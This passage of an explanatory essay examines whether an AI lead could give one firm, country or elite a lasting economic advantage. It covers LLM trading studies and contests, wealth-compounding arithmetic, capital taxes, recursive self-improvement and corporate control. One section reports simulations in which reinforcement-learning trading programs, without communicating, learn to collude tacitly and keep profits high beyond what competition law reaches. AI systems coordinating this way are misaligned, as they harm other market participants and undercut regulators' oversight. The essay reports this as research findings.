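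*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) may show an advantage disappearing in this way. Lopez-Lira and Tang asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, whether news headlines were good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. The headlines covered 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. An imaginary fund bought the shares with good news and shorted those with bad news. Prices took a day or two to reflect the news fully, especially bad news and news about small companies. For overnight news, the fund made 0.34% a day before trading costs.

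Trading costs would have wiped out that profit for most investors. If each purchase or sale cost 0.1%, replacing every holding and short position each day would cost the fund about 0.4% a day, more than it made. Lopez-Lira and Tang think that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could use the strategy, even though anyone could ask GPT-4 the same question.

The GPT-4 strategy also got worse over time. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, its average return above the interest rate divided by its volatility. The American stock market's long-run ratio is roughly 0.4. The strategy's ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices became more efficient as more people used language models.

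This cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest fall came before most people had access to such models. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. The starting figure of 6.54 may also have been partly luck, because a Sharpe ratio based on a single quarter has a margin of error of about 4 in either direction.

More capable models did better, which somewhat supports the view that a lead in AI brings profit. Over the whole period, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 with GPT-4 and 1.66 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and it lost money with most of the basic models. But OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 to anyone who wanted it.

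Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, studied a sample that included 644 hedge fund companies between 2016 and September 2024. Funds rarely disclose what software they use, so the researchers inferred AI use from trades. They asked ChatGPT 14 questions about each earnings call transcript, such as whether the company expected its revenue to rise. If the answers helped to explain a fund's trades better than ordinary financial data alone, the fund was probably using AI. By this measure, 21% of the hedge fund companies used AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024. A survey of 33 of them supported the measure.

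Sheng and colleagues ranked the companies by how much they relied on AI. After the release of GPT-3.5 in 2022, the risk-adjusted returns of a company three-quarters of the way up the ranking were 2–4 percentage points a year higher than those of a company a quarter of the way up. Before then, trading in line with the same signals had made no measurable difference.

Large, old and active hedge fund companies benefited from using AI, while small, young and less active ones saw no significant gains. A typical increase in reliance on AI (one standard deviation) raised returns by 1.32% a quarter at companies that had advertised AI jobs before ChatGPT came out, against 0.25% at the others. Mutual funds and other asset managers showed no clear improvement. All of these investors could use the same chatbot, so the difference probably came from their staff, their data and their freedom to act on what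 they learned.

The companies' advantage may not have lasted. Market makers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices when they fear that a customer knows more than they do. In 2022 they did this in shares that AI-using funds traded heavily, but by 2024, when most hedge funds were using AI, the effect had disappeared. The estimates of returns are also incomplete, because they come from the shareholdings that funds report each quarter, which leave out short positions and anything a fund buys and sells within the quarter.

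*Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu, covers 7,896 American hedge funds between 2005 and 2024. The researchers counted a fund as AI-driven only if it described using AI to predict prices and generate trading signals. Before 2017, these funds beat other hedge funds by about half a percentage point a month. After that, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Early adopters lost their advantage too.

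The AI-driven funds managed only about $12 billion in 2024, less than a fifth of what Citadel's hedge fund manages, so they seem too small to have competed away their profits among themselves. Other firms may have been using similar methods without advertising them. The AI-driven group may also leave out the most secretive firms, including any that kept an edge.

It is unclear whether AI-driven funds make similar trades. Chen, Sialm and Xu reported in the August 2025 abstract of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* that these funds' returns moved together more than those of other funds. The result is reversed in the 2026 summary, where the average correlation is 0.021 for AI-driven funds and 0.124 for the rest. If the newer figures are right, the funds mostly look for different opportunities, which should make their profits last longer.

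AI may also be shifting competition towards short-term forecasts. Huang and You (2026), in *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, found that mutual funds that adopt AI gather more information about companies' near-term results and less about their long-term prospects. Share prices then reflect the next earnings more accurately and the more distant future less accurately. Investors who can forecast further ahead therefore have more to gain, and under the square-root law a long-term forecast can be worth far more than a short-term one.

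### Testing a model that knows what happened

Traders usually test a new strategy on past prices, a procedure called backtesting. This works badly for language models because their training data include accounts of what happened. A model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 has already been trained on reports that the pandemic made share prices collapse and that they soon recovered. Researchers call this problem look-ahead bias.

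Even a little of this knowledge can make a useless model look excellent. Suppose a model has memorized the right answer for 1.5% of its trades and guesses the rest at random. It will be right 50.75% of the time, the figure Robert Mercer gave for Renaissance. In live trading it would have no memorized answers to use, and its success rate would fall to 50%.

Telling the model to ignore what it learned in training is unreliable, since what it learned about one event affects how it interprets others. It is safer to test only on events from after its training data end. Lopez-Lira and Tang started in October 2021 because the training data of the version they tested ended in September. But this leaves little history to test on, and the usable period starts over with each new model. If a model's data end in January 2026, a researcher in November has only ten months of prices to work with.

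DeHaan and his colleagues mostly avoided the problem because their program learned only from data available before each trade. But they chose the method and the variables decades later, when they could know which ones tended to work.

### Trading contests between language models

Testing AI models on live markets avoids look-ahead bias, because tomorrow's prices can't be in their training data. Yu, Li and You (2025) argue in *LiveTradeBench* that live markets also test how a model copes with changing conditions and uncertainty, which ordinary benchmarks leave out.

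The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 began on 18 October 2025. Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days without human help. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) reports that the models received prices and other market data but no news, and could trade every three minutes.

Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, won a crypto trading contest between AI models with a gain of 22.3%, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek, gained 4.89%. All four American models lost money, and GPT-5 lost more than 62%. Nof1 warned that early results "may be the result of luck", according to Stocktwits' *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models*.

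Ross tested that possibility partway through the contest, when Qwen and DeepSeek had each more than doubled their money. He simulated random trading in the same cryptocurrencies, with similar leverage and about as many trades. About 10% of the simulations did as well as the best model had so far. If six people traded at random independently, there would be a 47% chance that at least one did that well. Qwen and DeepSeek then lost most of their gains before the contest ended.

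Seventeen days is far too short to identify a good trader. Someone with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be very good over a whole career, needs about four years of results before the average return is twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. To reach that threshold in 17 days, a trader would need a Sharpe ratio above 9.

Nof1 later entered eight models in four more contests, again giving each model $10,000 per contest. The models traded American technology shares for two weeks under different instructions, such as trading defensively or using high leverage. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the money, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the best result. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions.

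Frequent trading can explain much of a loss like this. If each of those 1,418 trades used a tenth of the account and cost 0.1% of the amount traded, Qwen would have lost 14% of its money to costs alone.

The University of Hong Kong's business school ran a longer test in spring 2026, mostly in currencies. The school's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports that ten models started with $100,000 each and traded for six weeks on live data. The results ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, which had made money in the first Alpha Arena.

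The Hong Kong researchers point out that the models that did best in their earlier reasoning tests were not always the best traders. But six weeks of trading results are mostly luck, so the two rankings would probably differ even if better reasoning did help. The difference is therefore only weak evidence against the argument about a technological elite, which would be weaker if the group with the best general AI did not necessarily have the best trading AI.

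Jim Moran, who writes the investment blog Flat Circle, looked at 11 trading contests between AI models. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two of them. Losses across many contests are more informative than losses in one, and this pattern suggests that general-purpose models with simple instructions were not good traders, at least up to spring 2026.

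A trading firm could probably get more out of the same models. Moran expects the models to do better inside a leading hedge fund, which has private research and lower trading costs. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, says language models need a sophisticated system around them to have even a chance of making money. If so, the firms that already have such systems gain the most from a better model.

Public contests may also miss the best results. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading program he follows has shown a lasting edge. But he added that when such programs start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while". Their owners would earn more by trading than by publishing the results.

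### When trading programs stop competing

So far, competition has been the main reason to expect profits from AI to shrink. But the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji used simulations to show how trading programs could keep profits high without any agreement between their owners.

The earlier example of a share with a 0.5% edge shows why this might happen. If two funds have the same forecast and compete normally, each buys $20 million of shares and makes $20,000. If each buys only $13.9 million, the price rises less and each makes about $23,000. But either fund could then make about $26,700 by buying $22.6 million while the other still buys $13.9 million, and the other would make only about $16,400.

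Both funds have a reason to buy more if they face each other only once. But if they meet every day and one buys more, the other can respond by going back to normal competition. The fund that bought more would then make about $3,000 a day less than if both had held back, and would lose its one-day gain of about $3,500 within two days.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji put several programs with the same private information into a simulated market. Each used reinforcement learning, trying different order sizes and gradually favouring those that had earned the most. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less than normal competitors would, and so made more money.

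This happened in two ways. When others did little random trading, a program that traded too much moved the price noticeably. The other programs learned to respond by trading aggressively for a while, which made trading too much unprofitable. When others did a lot of random trading, the programs held back because of a flaw in how they learned. A program might try a large order, lose money through bad luck and rarely try such an order again. Since all the programs made this mistake, they became too cautious.

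Several firms could therefore have good AI without competing away the profits, so competition would narrow the gap less than the simple theory suggests. In the example with ten funds, each gets about $1,350 under normal competition but would get about $4,600 if they all held back. Regulators might struggle to respond, because competition law mostly deals with agreements and the funds would not have made one.

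Still, the firms would share these profits, so the simulations are better evidence for a lasting group of winners than for a single one. A new firm with equally good forecasts could enter and trade more aggressively. Real trading firms also monitor and change their programs, and may not leave them in the same market long enough for the programs to learn this behavior.

There is some evidence that programs have not held back from trading on what they know on a large scale so far. If they had, prices should reflect news more slowly. But Sheng and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, prices reacted faster to earnings news in the shares that AI-using hedge funds owned most heavily.

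### Computing costs and "bulldozers"

In 2026, people at two companies Ken Griffin controls gave very different views of the gap. In June, an analyst at his market maker, Citadel Securities, wrote that the firms adopting AI would probably be the few "with the balance sheets to absorb the compute cost", according to Semafor. In October, Griffin told a conference held by his hedge fund, Citadel, that his own competitive advantages were being "filled in by bulldozers", according to Financial Express. He was presumably referring to moats, as investors often call lasting advantages.

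Early in the year Griffin called AI "garbage". By May he told an audience that its abilities depressed him, after he had watched it do in a few hours work that took employees with master's degrees and doctorates four to six weeks. If any fund can buy that work, Citadel gains less from being able to hire so many such employees.

The analyst's point about cost is plausible for heavy users of the newest models. Situational Awareness spent roughly $20 million a year on Claude. That would be about 0.03% of the money Citadel manages, but 4% of a $500 million fund, which is more than most investors would pay in annual fees. But Griffin also said that cheaper open-source models can do some tasks as well as expensive ones, so a small fund could get much of the benefit for less. Bigger firms would keep a real advantage only where the newest model noticeably improves forecasts, though in trading even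 a slightly better forecast can earn much more.

Griffin said in October that human researchers still generate most of Citadel's returns, while trading has become the most automated part of the business. Citadel also has advantages that have little to do with analysis, such as the cash that let it buy Situational Awareness's portfolio in July. AI may soon help a small fund value such a portfolio overnight, but the fund would still need billions of dollars to buy it.

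## How an early lead could compound

Besides trading, a group with the best AI could increase its lead by selling access to the AI, owning assets that grow faster than other people's, or using the AI to help build its successor.

### Selling the model or trading with it

Jane Street earned $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025, about 0.08% of the $50 trillion the world spends on labour each year. An AI developer could match that revenue by doing 0.08% of the world's paid work and charging the going rate, or by doing 0.8% and charging a tenth of that rate.

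A forecast loses most of its value when other traders have it too, but an AI that does useful work remains valuable when many people use it. If it saves one accountant two hours a day, it can do the same for a million others, and each of them will pay for it. A trading strategy can also profitably invest only a limited amount of money, while an AI developer can keep adding customers as long as it has the computers to serve them.

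A developer could try to do both by trading with each new model for a few months before releasing it. If the new model would add $10 billion a year in sales, holding it back for three months would cost $2.5 billion. Under the square-root law, a 0.5% edge in every share in the world on every trading day would earn about $2.4 billion in that time. The trading would therefore have to be extraordinarily good just to make up for the lost sales. The delay would cost less if no rival had a comparable model, because customers couldn't buy one elsewhere.

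Selling access to an advanced AI makes a lead harder to keep, because it spreads the capability. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that rivals can train their own models on the answers they buy. Even an announcement can help rivals. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model, it published a graph of how the results improved with more computing time, and the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

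Selling also leaves part of the gains with the customers. Forethought imagines American AI telling workers in Germany how to make advanced robots in existing factories there. A single AI company could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the profit, but if several companies competed for the work, the factory owners might keep most of it. The robots would be in Germany either way. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, mentions railways as an older example. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who could now ship goods cheaply, not to the railways' engineers or owners.

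### The arithmetic of ownership

A group could also get ahead by owning things that grow faster than what everyone else owns. Suppose it has a share s of the world's wealth, and its return exceeds other people's by d a year, continuously compounded. The ratio of its wealth to everyone else's starts at s/(1 − s) and grows at the rate d. The group owns half of everything when the ratio reaches 1, which takes:

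years to reach half = ln((1 − s)/s) / d

A group that starts with 1% of all wealth needs about 46 years to reach half if its return is ten percentage points higher than everyone else's, and about 9 years if it is 50 points higher. Most of the gain comes late. With a ten-point advantage, the group has only 2.7% after ten years and 17% after thirty, but 80% after sixty.

The starting share matters less than one might expect. If a group's wealth grew ten percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, starting with 0.1% of the total instead of 1% would delay it from overtaking the rest by 23 years. The three richest men have about $1 trillion between them, and Forethought estimates the world's productive physical capital at around $400 trillion. With the same growth advantage, their $1 trillion would overtake the rest in about 60 years.

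The formula assumes that the group spends nothing, pays no more tax than anyone else, and earns the same high return however rich it gets. If it spent 3% of its wealth a year and other people spent nothing, its advantage would fall from ten points to seven, and it would need 66 years instead of 46. Inheritance reduces each person's share but not the group's. Splitting a fortune between two children every 30 years lowers the annual growth of each family branch's wealth by about 2.3 points.

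Falling returns are the hardest of these problems to avoid. They probably explain why Medallion's owners withdrew its profits. A group that meant to own half the world would need many more good investments than share trading offers.

### Capital that no longer needs workers

Trammell and Patel think full automation might provide that supply. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because machines have needed workers, so each additional machine has been worth less than the last.

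A delivery firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh van. If van owners keep buying more, each van earns less and drivers can ask for higher wages. But if the vans drive themselves, the eleventh can earn nearly as much as the tenth. The owners can keep getting richer, and wages no longer rise to correct the imbalance between owners and workers.

The historical evidence is fairly strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. In developed countries, owners of capital have received 20% to 40% of national income, with no lasting upward trend until recently.

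After full automation, nearly all income would come from owning assets, and ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for shares. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the listed shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%.

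Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no sudden losses. The highest coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing, because the rich will probably still save more and have better investments. Young firms often grow fastest while they are private and closed to small investors, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

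Trammell and Patel expect the eventual winners to be the people who start out richest, save the most, take roughly the amount of risk the Kelly rule recommends, and can stop their heirs from spending the money. They don't include trading skill because they expect people with the same budget to be able to buy equally good AI investment advice. They think an automated Jane Street might do better for a while because of what it already knew, but they expect that knowledge to go out of date.

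This forecast is about a rich class, not a single group that nobody can catch. It also assumes that the best AI is for sale. If a few people kept it for themselves, they might earn higher returns than other rich people and become increasingly richer than them too.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) describes an even more extreme outcome, a "capital singularity". Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and the people who produce it struggle to get paid. Companies with enough money and computing power can still profit by combining information on a huge scale. Every merger makes these companies stronger than they were separately, so Vincent and colleagues see no natural limit to this concentration until very few actors, or only one, hold nearly all financial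 and informational power.

Vincent and colleagues assert, without showing, that mergers would always have this effect. Medallion is a counterexample, because more money lowered its return. Cheap copying also works against the biggest companies, and Vincent and colleagues note that AI developers try to train their models on the output of the leading ones.

### The economists' replies

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise to perhaps 70% or 80%. He argues that it could approach 100% only if people became worthless at every task or capital kept growing without limit. Unlimited growth would require new machines to keep earning enough to attract savings, no matter how many already exist.

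Albrecht thinks rapid progress makes it harder for an early lead to compound, because machines become obsolete sooner. If AI chips lose 30% of their value each year and savers want a 3% return, a new chip has to earn 33% of its price each year to be worth buying. Capital would stop accumulating if the return fell below that rate. However, the calculation includes the loss on old chips but not the benefit of cheaper new ones. An investor whose chip has lost 30% of its value because a better one came out can also buy the better one.

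Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a follow-up to Trammell and Patel's essay, replies that labour's share falls towards zero in every standard model if automation goes far enough. Albrecht mainly doubts that it will go that far. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Trammell and Patel that Piketty was wrong about the past, but finds some of their assumptions about the future absurd, including the unstated one that the world will continue to support human life.

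An elite could receive a large share of the world's income even if labour's share never fell to zero. If capital received 70% of all income and one group owned half the capital, that group would receive 35% of the world's income. It matters more whether one group's capital can keep growing faster than other people's. Albrecht's model does not address this, because he deliberately simplifies inequality to a division between workers and owners.

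### Taxes, public stakes and the Windfall Clause

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a highly progressive worldwide tax on capital. The tax has to cancel d in the wealth formula. If a group's return is ten percentage points higher than everyone else's, an extra 10% annual tax on its wealth would stop its share of total wealth from growing. Trammell and Patel also propose taxing large inheritances, making it easier for small investors to pool their money, encouraging fast-growing firms to list their shares, and perhaps requiring rich people to spend a minimum proportion of their wealth.

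Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying much of a capital tax. Suppose savers want 4% a year after tax. With a 20% tax on returns, an investment has to earn 5% before tax, so nobody builds the factories that would earn between 4% and 5%. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. A worldwide agreement would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still save less and spend more.

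This argument is good as long as most people live on wages, but it weakens as automation advances, since people who earn little from work have little to lose from lower wages. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, but see no other way to limit inequality. Natural resources would be easier to tax because nobody can move land abroad, but they account for only about 5% of world income.

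Collecting the tax might also become harder. Suppose two countries start with equal capital, and investors then put all their new money into the one with the lower tax. If capital earns 5% a year, it will take that country around a decade to have twice as much capital as the other. If capital earns 100%, it will take a year at most. A tax haven might then grow so large that other countries could no longer threaten it with sanctions.

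A public stake avoids some of these problems. If a government owns part of an AI company, the public's stake grows as fast as other shareholders' stakes, without a new tax each year. Governments already do something similar with oil money. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend. But officials who control a large stake in the most powerful companies could become an elite themselves.

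The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, relies on companies instead. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any profit above a threshold such as 1% of world GDP, currently $1.1 trillion. If the company promised half of anything above that and made $1.5 trillion, it would owe $200 billion. Companies are easier to sign up now because such profits are so unlikely that the promise costs them almost nothing.

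The clause would do little to stop a company that wanted power more than profit. If the company spent all its income on data centres and research, it might report no profit and owe nothing while its lead kept growing. It would also be strongest, and hardest to sue, when the payments came due. A company can also drop a voluntary limit before then, as OpenAI did when it removed the cap on its investors' profits in its 2025 restructuring.

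Vincent and colleagues propose giving more power to the people who supply data to AI companies. Journalists, researchers and others would form joint organisations to negotiate how their data is used and paid for, and regulators would confirm that this did not break competition law. The proposal might raise the cost of building AI, though a very rich company could afford this more easily than a small rival.

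All of these remedies need political support, and the rich may be able to block them. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* that AI would have done less harm in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, which had steeply progressive taxes and strict competition policy, than in today's America, where a few billionaires have enormous political influence. If he is right, such measures would be easier to pass before AI made anyone much richer.

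### When AI improves AI

A lead in AI research could grow without anyone buying or selling anything if each generation of AI helped to build the next. Whether the lead would grow depends on how progress speeds up.

If capability grows by the same factor F every year, a group that is T years ahead always leads by the same ratio, F^T. For example, if capability quadruples every year, a group with a six-month lead is always twice as capable as the group behind it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that AI was improving as if developers multiplied their training compute by more than 30 each year. At a factor of 30, a six-month lead is equivalent to having 5.5 times the compute, and this ratio also stays constant.

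Superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises, makes the ratio increase. In one simple version, capability is proportional to 1 divided by the time left before some date, at which it would become infinite. If the leader has τ years left and the follower is T years behind, the ratio between them is:

ratio = 1 + T/τ

If a leader and a follower grow along the same hyperbolic curve six months apart, the ratio between them rises as the leader nears the date when its curve goes to infinity. The leader's level is 1.1 times the follower's five years before that date, 2 times six months before it, and 7 times one month before it. The follower hasn't slowed down and is still exactly six months behind, but the leader now gains far more in six months.

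Nothing real becomes infinite, so growth must eventually slow down. Suppose both sides face the same ceiling, and the leader reaches it a month before its growth curve would have become infinite, when it is seven times as capable as the follower. The leader then stops improving, and the follower catches up six months later. This kind of lead is temporary unless the leader uses it to get something it can keep.

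MacAskill and Moorhouse, two philosophers at Forethought, suggest that a company or country that was briefly far ahead could buy up rare minerals and the best sites for power stations, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape regulation in its favour. It might also claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so whoever captured even a little of the rest would have far more energy than everyone on earth combined. Governments could prevent some of this by agreeing in advance who may own what.

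### Is the feedback strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when AI research would accelerate without any increase in staff or compute. It measures progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute. Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps to find it.

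Each effect has an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in research output that follows from a 1% change in efficiency. Progress accelerates by itself if:

direct effect + effect through better AI > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.6 and the effect through better AI is 0.3, for a total of 0.9. Each doubling of efficiency then lowers its growth rate by about 7%, and progress gradually slows unless people add more resources. If the effect through better AI rises to 0.5, the total is 1.1, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7%. The superexponential case in which a six-month lead reaches a ratio of 7 assumes a total of 2, which is a much stronger condition than exceeding 1.

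To compare this with real data, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many AI tests. They estimate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, research productivity doubles every eight points, rather than the five needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

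The feedback therefore still seems too weak to pass the threshold, but Cunningham and colleagues say it has been strengthening and could pass it soon. They call their estimate rough. It depends partly on people's impressions of their own productivity, and past improvements in algorithms came while developers were also using more compute each year. They add that AI could become much better at AI research without improving as fast at other valuable work, in which case a lead might grow without bringing in much more money.

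A large gain in one task can have a smaller effect overall. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, 80% in one report (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) and over 90% in another (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). The bottleneck is now human code review. By Amdahl's law, if writing code took half of a project's time and AI made it ten times faster, the whole project would go only 1.8 times faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would go only twice as fast.

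Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The Decoder reports that the company nevertheless considers a future stall unlikely and thinks a company of 100 people may be able to do the work of 10,000 or more, with people still choosing the direction. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people judge Claude, so its expectations are weaker evidence than its measurements.

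*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the one for epidemics. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original. The speed of progress alone does not show whether the number is above 1, because progress can be fast below 1, for example when companies are spending more, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

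Stronger feedback would also help rivals if they could use the same AI. Suppose a developer's private model is three points ahead of the best one its competitors can use. At 9% per point, the developer's research would be about 30% more productive, so with equal staff and compute it would do in ten months what took its competitors thirteen. If it sold the new model immediately, competitors would use it in their research too, and most of this advantage would disappear.

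Leads showed little sign of widening in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in March the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. A 25-point gap means that voters would prefer the leader about 54% of the time. But people who ask everyday questions may not notice which model is better at AI research, and companies may keep their best models private.

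### Outgrowing the world

Forethought applies the same reasoning to whole economies. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output, so growth may keep speeding up. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and the largest economy eventually produces nearly everything. But countries that trade grow as a bloc, so a country would need more than half of world GDP to outgrow the rest.

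Forethought thinks the United States could go from about 25% of world GDP today to 70%, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share can't exceed 100%, so the comparison makes sense only for the ratio between the American economy and the rest of the world's. If that ratio rose eightfold, from one-third to eight-thirds, the United States would have about 73% of world GDP, close to Forethought's figure.

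Forethought considers the spread of technology the best objection. To prevent that spread, a country would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, which would make it poorer at first, and keep out spies and hackers. On the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI did all the research, because no human employee would know them. The commenter concludes that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Leaving research to AI may prevent leaks from researchers, but it would not stop customers from learning from whatever the country sold.

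A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals. Forethought still considers a company less likely to outgrow the world, because it would first need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. In Forethought's example, a company acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories and has nine months before a rival catches up. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the world's $400 trillion, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings.

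Forethought originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after AI reached human level. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world didn't grow. Forethought later added that AI might be far beyond human level by then, which would make faster doubling more plausible.

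MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to think robots could multiply quickly at first. A robot that cost $100,000 and worked around the clock might replace the hours of five workers who each earn $50,000 a year. After running costs of $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in less than six months. But the calculation uses today's wages, and a company with millions of robots would drive down the price of the work they did. The company would also have to get materials, electricity and land for the robots while its own government could see it becoming a possible military rival.

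## Whether organisations or individuals would hold the power

Even if a company outgrew the rest of the world, the person running it might not control it. Critics of the argument about a technological elite say large organisations depend on too many people for any one person to use them as a personal tool.

### Owners, managers and experts

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that owning a company is different from controlling it. By their count, managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, because no shareholder owned enough to overrule them.

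Dispersed ownership is less common outside the United States. A 1999 study by Rafael La Porta and two colleagues found that only 36% of the largest listed companies in 27 rich economies had no dominant owner. Families controlled 30% and governments 18%. Berle and Means also classed about a fifth of the companies they studied as controlled through a "legal device", such as non-voting shares, which let a few people control much more than they owned. The founders of AI companies use similar devices today.

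The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The New Industrial State* (1967) that even top managers did not really run large companies. Designing an aircraft, for example, takes metallurgists, engineers, lawyers and market researchers, and no chief executive knows enough to overrule them safely. Galbraith called everyone who contributes knowledge to such decisions the "technostructure".

Ken Griffin's Citadel seems to fit this description. Its staff turn over quickly, yet it keeps making money, and Semafor concludes that its intelligence "now lives in the firm, not in any one head". But if the firm can do without any particular analyst, no analyst has much power over Griffin.

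Galbraith thought power went to whoever supplied the resource that was hardest to obtain, which had once been land, then capital, and by his time organised expertise. If AI makes expertise easy to obtain while computing power stays scarce, the same reasoning implies that power would return to the owners of capital.

### Why leaders need supporters

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists developed a more general version of the critics' argument in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They argue that every leader, even a dictator, depends on a "winning coalition" of supporters who could bring the leader down by defecting. The leader draws them from a larger group, the "selectorate", and rewards them for staying loyal.

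Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to hand out and needs 1,000 supporters from 10,000 eligible people. Each supporter gets $1 million a year. A rival who took over would also need only 1,000 supporters. If the rival picked them at random from the same 10,000, a supporter who had defected would have a 10% chance of keeping a place, worth $100,000 a year on average. The rival would therefore have to offer a very large reward up front to win anyone over.

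Now suppose AI does most of the supporters' work and the ruler needs only 100 of them. Each gets $10 million a year and has a 1% chance of a place under a rival, so defecting would still bring in an average of only $100,000 a year. A supporter who defects therefore loses an average of $9.9 million a year, eleven times the earlier $900,000. On this model, AI could make a leader safer long before it replaced all the supporters, although 100 people might also find it easier to organise a plot than 1,000 would.

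Supporters do sometimes disobey at the decisive moment. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

### OpenAI, November 2023

The best-known test of these ideas at an AI company began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and it could dismiss him without permission from investors or staff. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board.

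After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to dismiss Altman as a member of the board. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

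The employees could in practice overrule the board, even though the board had formal authority over Altman. Their threat to move to Microsoft was credible partly because Microsoft had the computers they would need. The employees also had money at stake, since they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

The critics are right that a leader needs the staff. But OpenAI's staff used their power to reinstate Sam Altman and remove board members who had tried to check him. About 700 employees threatened to leave, and the board could have let them go if AI had been doing most of the company's research.

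Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its non-profit owns roughly a quarter of the company and appoints the directors, so a board can still dismiss the chief executive. As in 2023, whether the dismissal lasted would depend on which employees were willing to leave.

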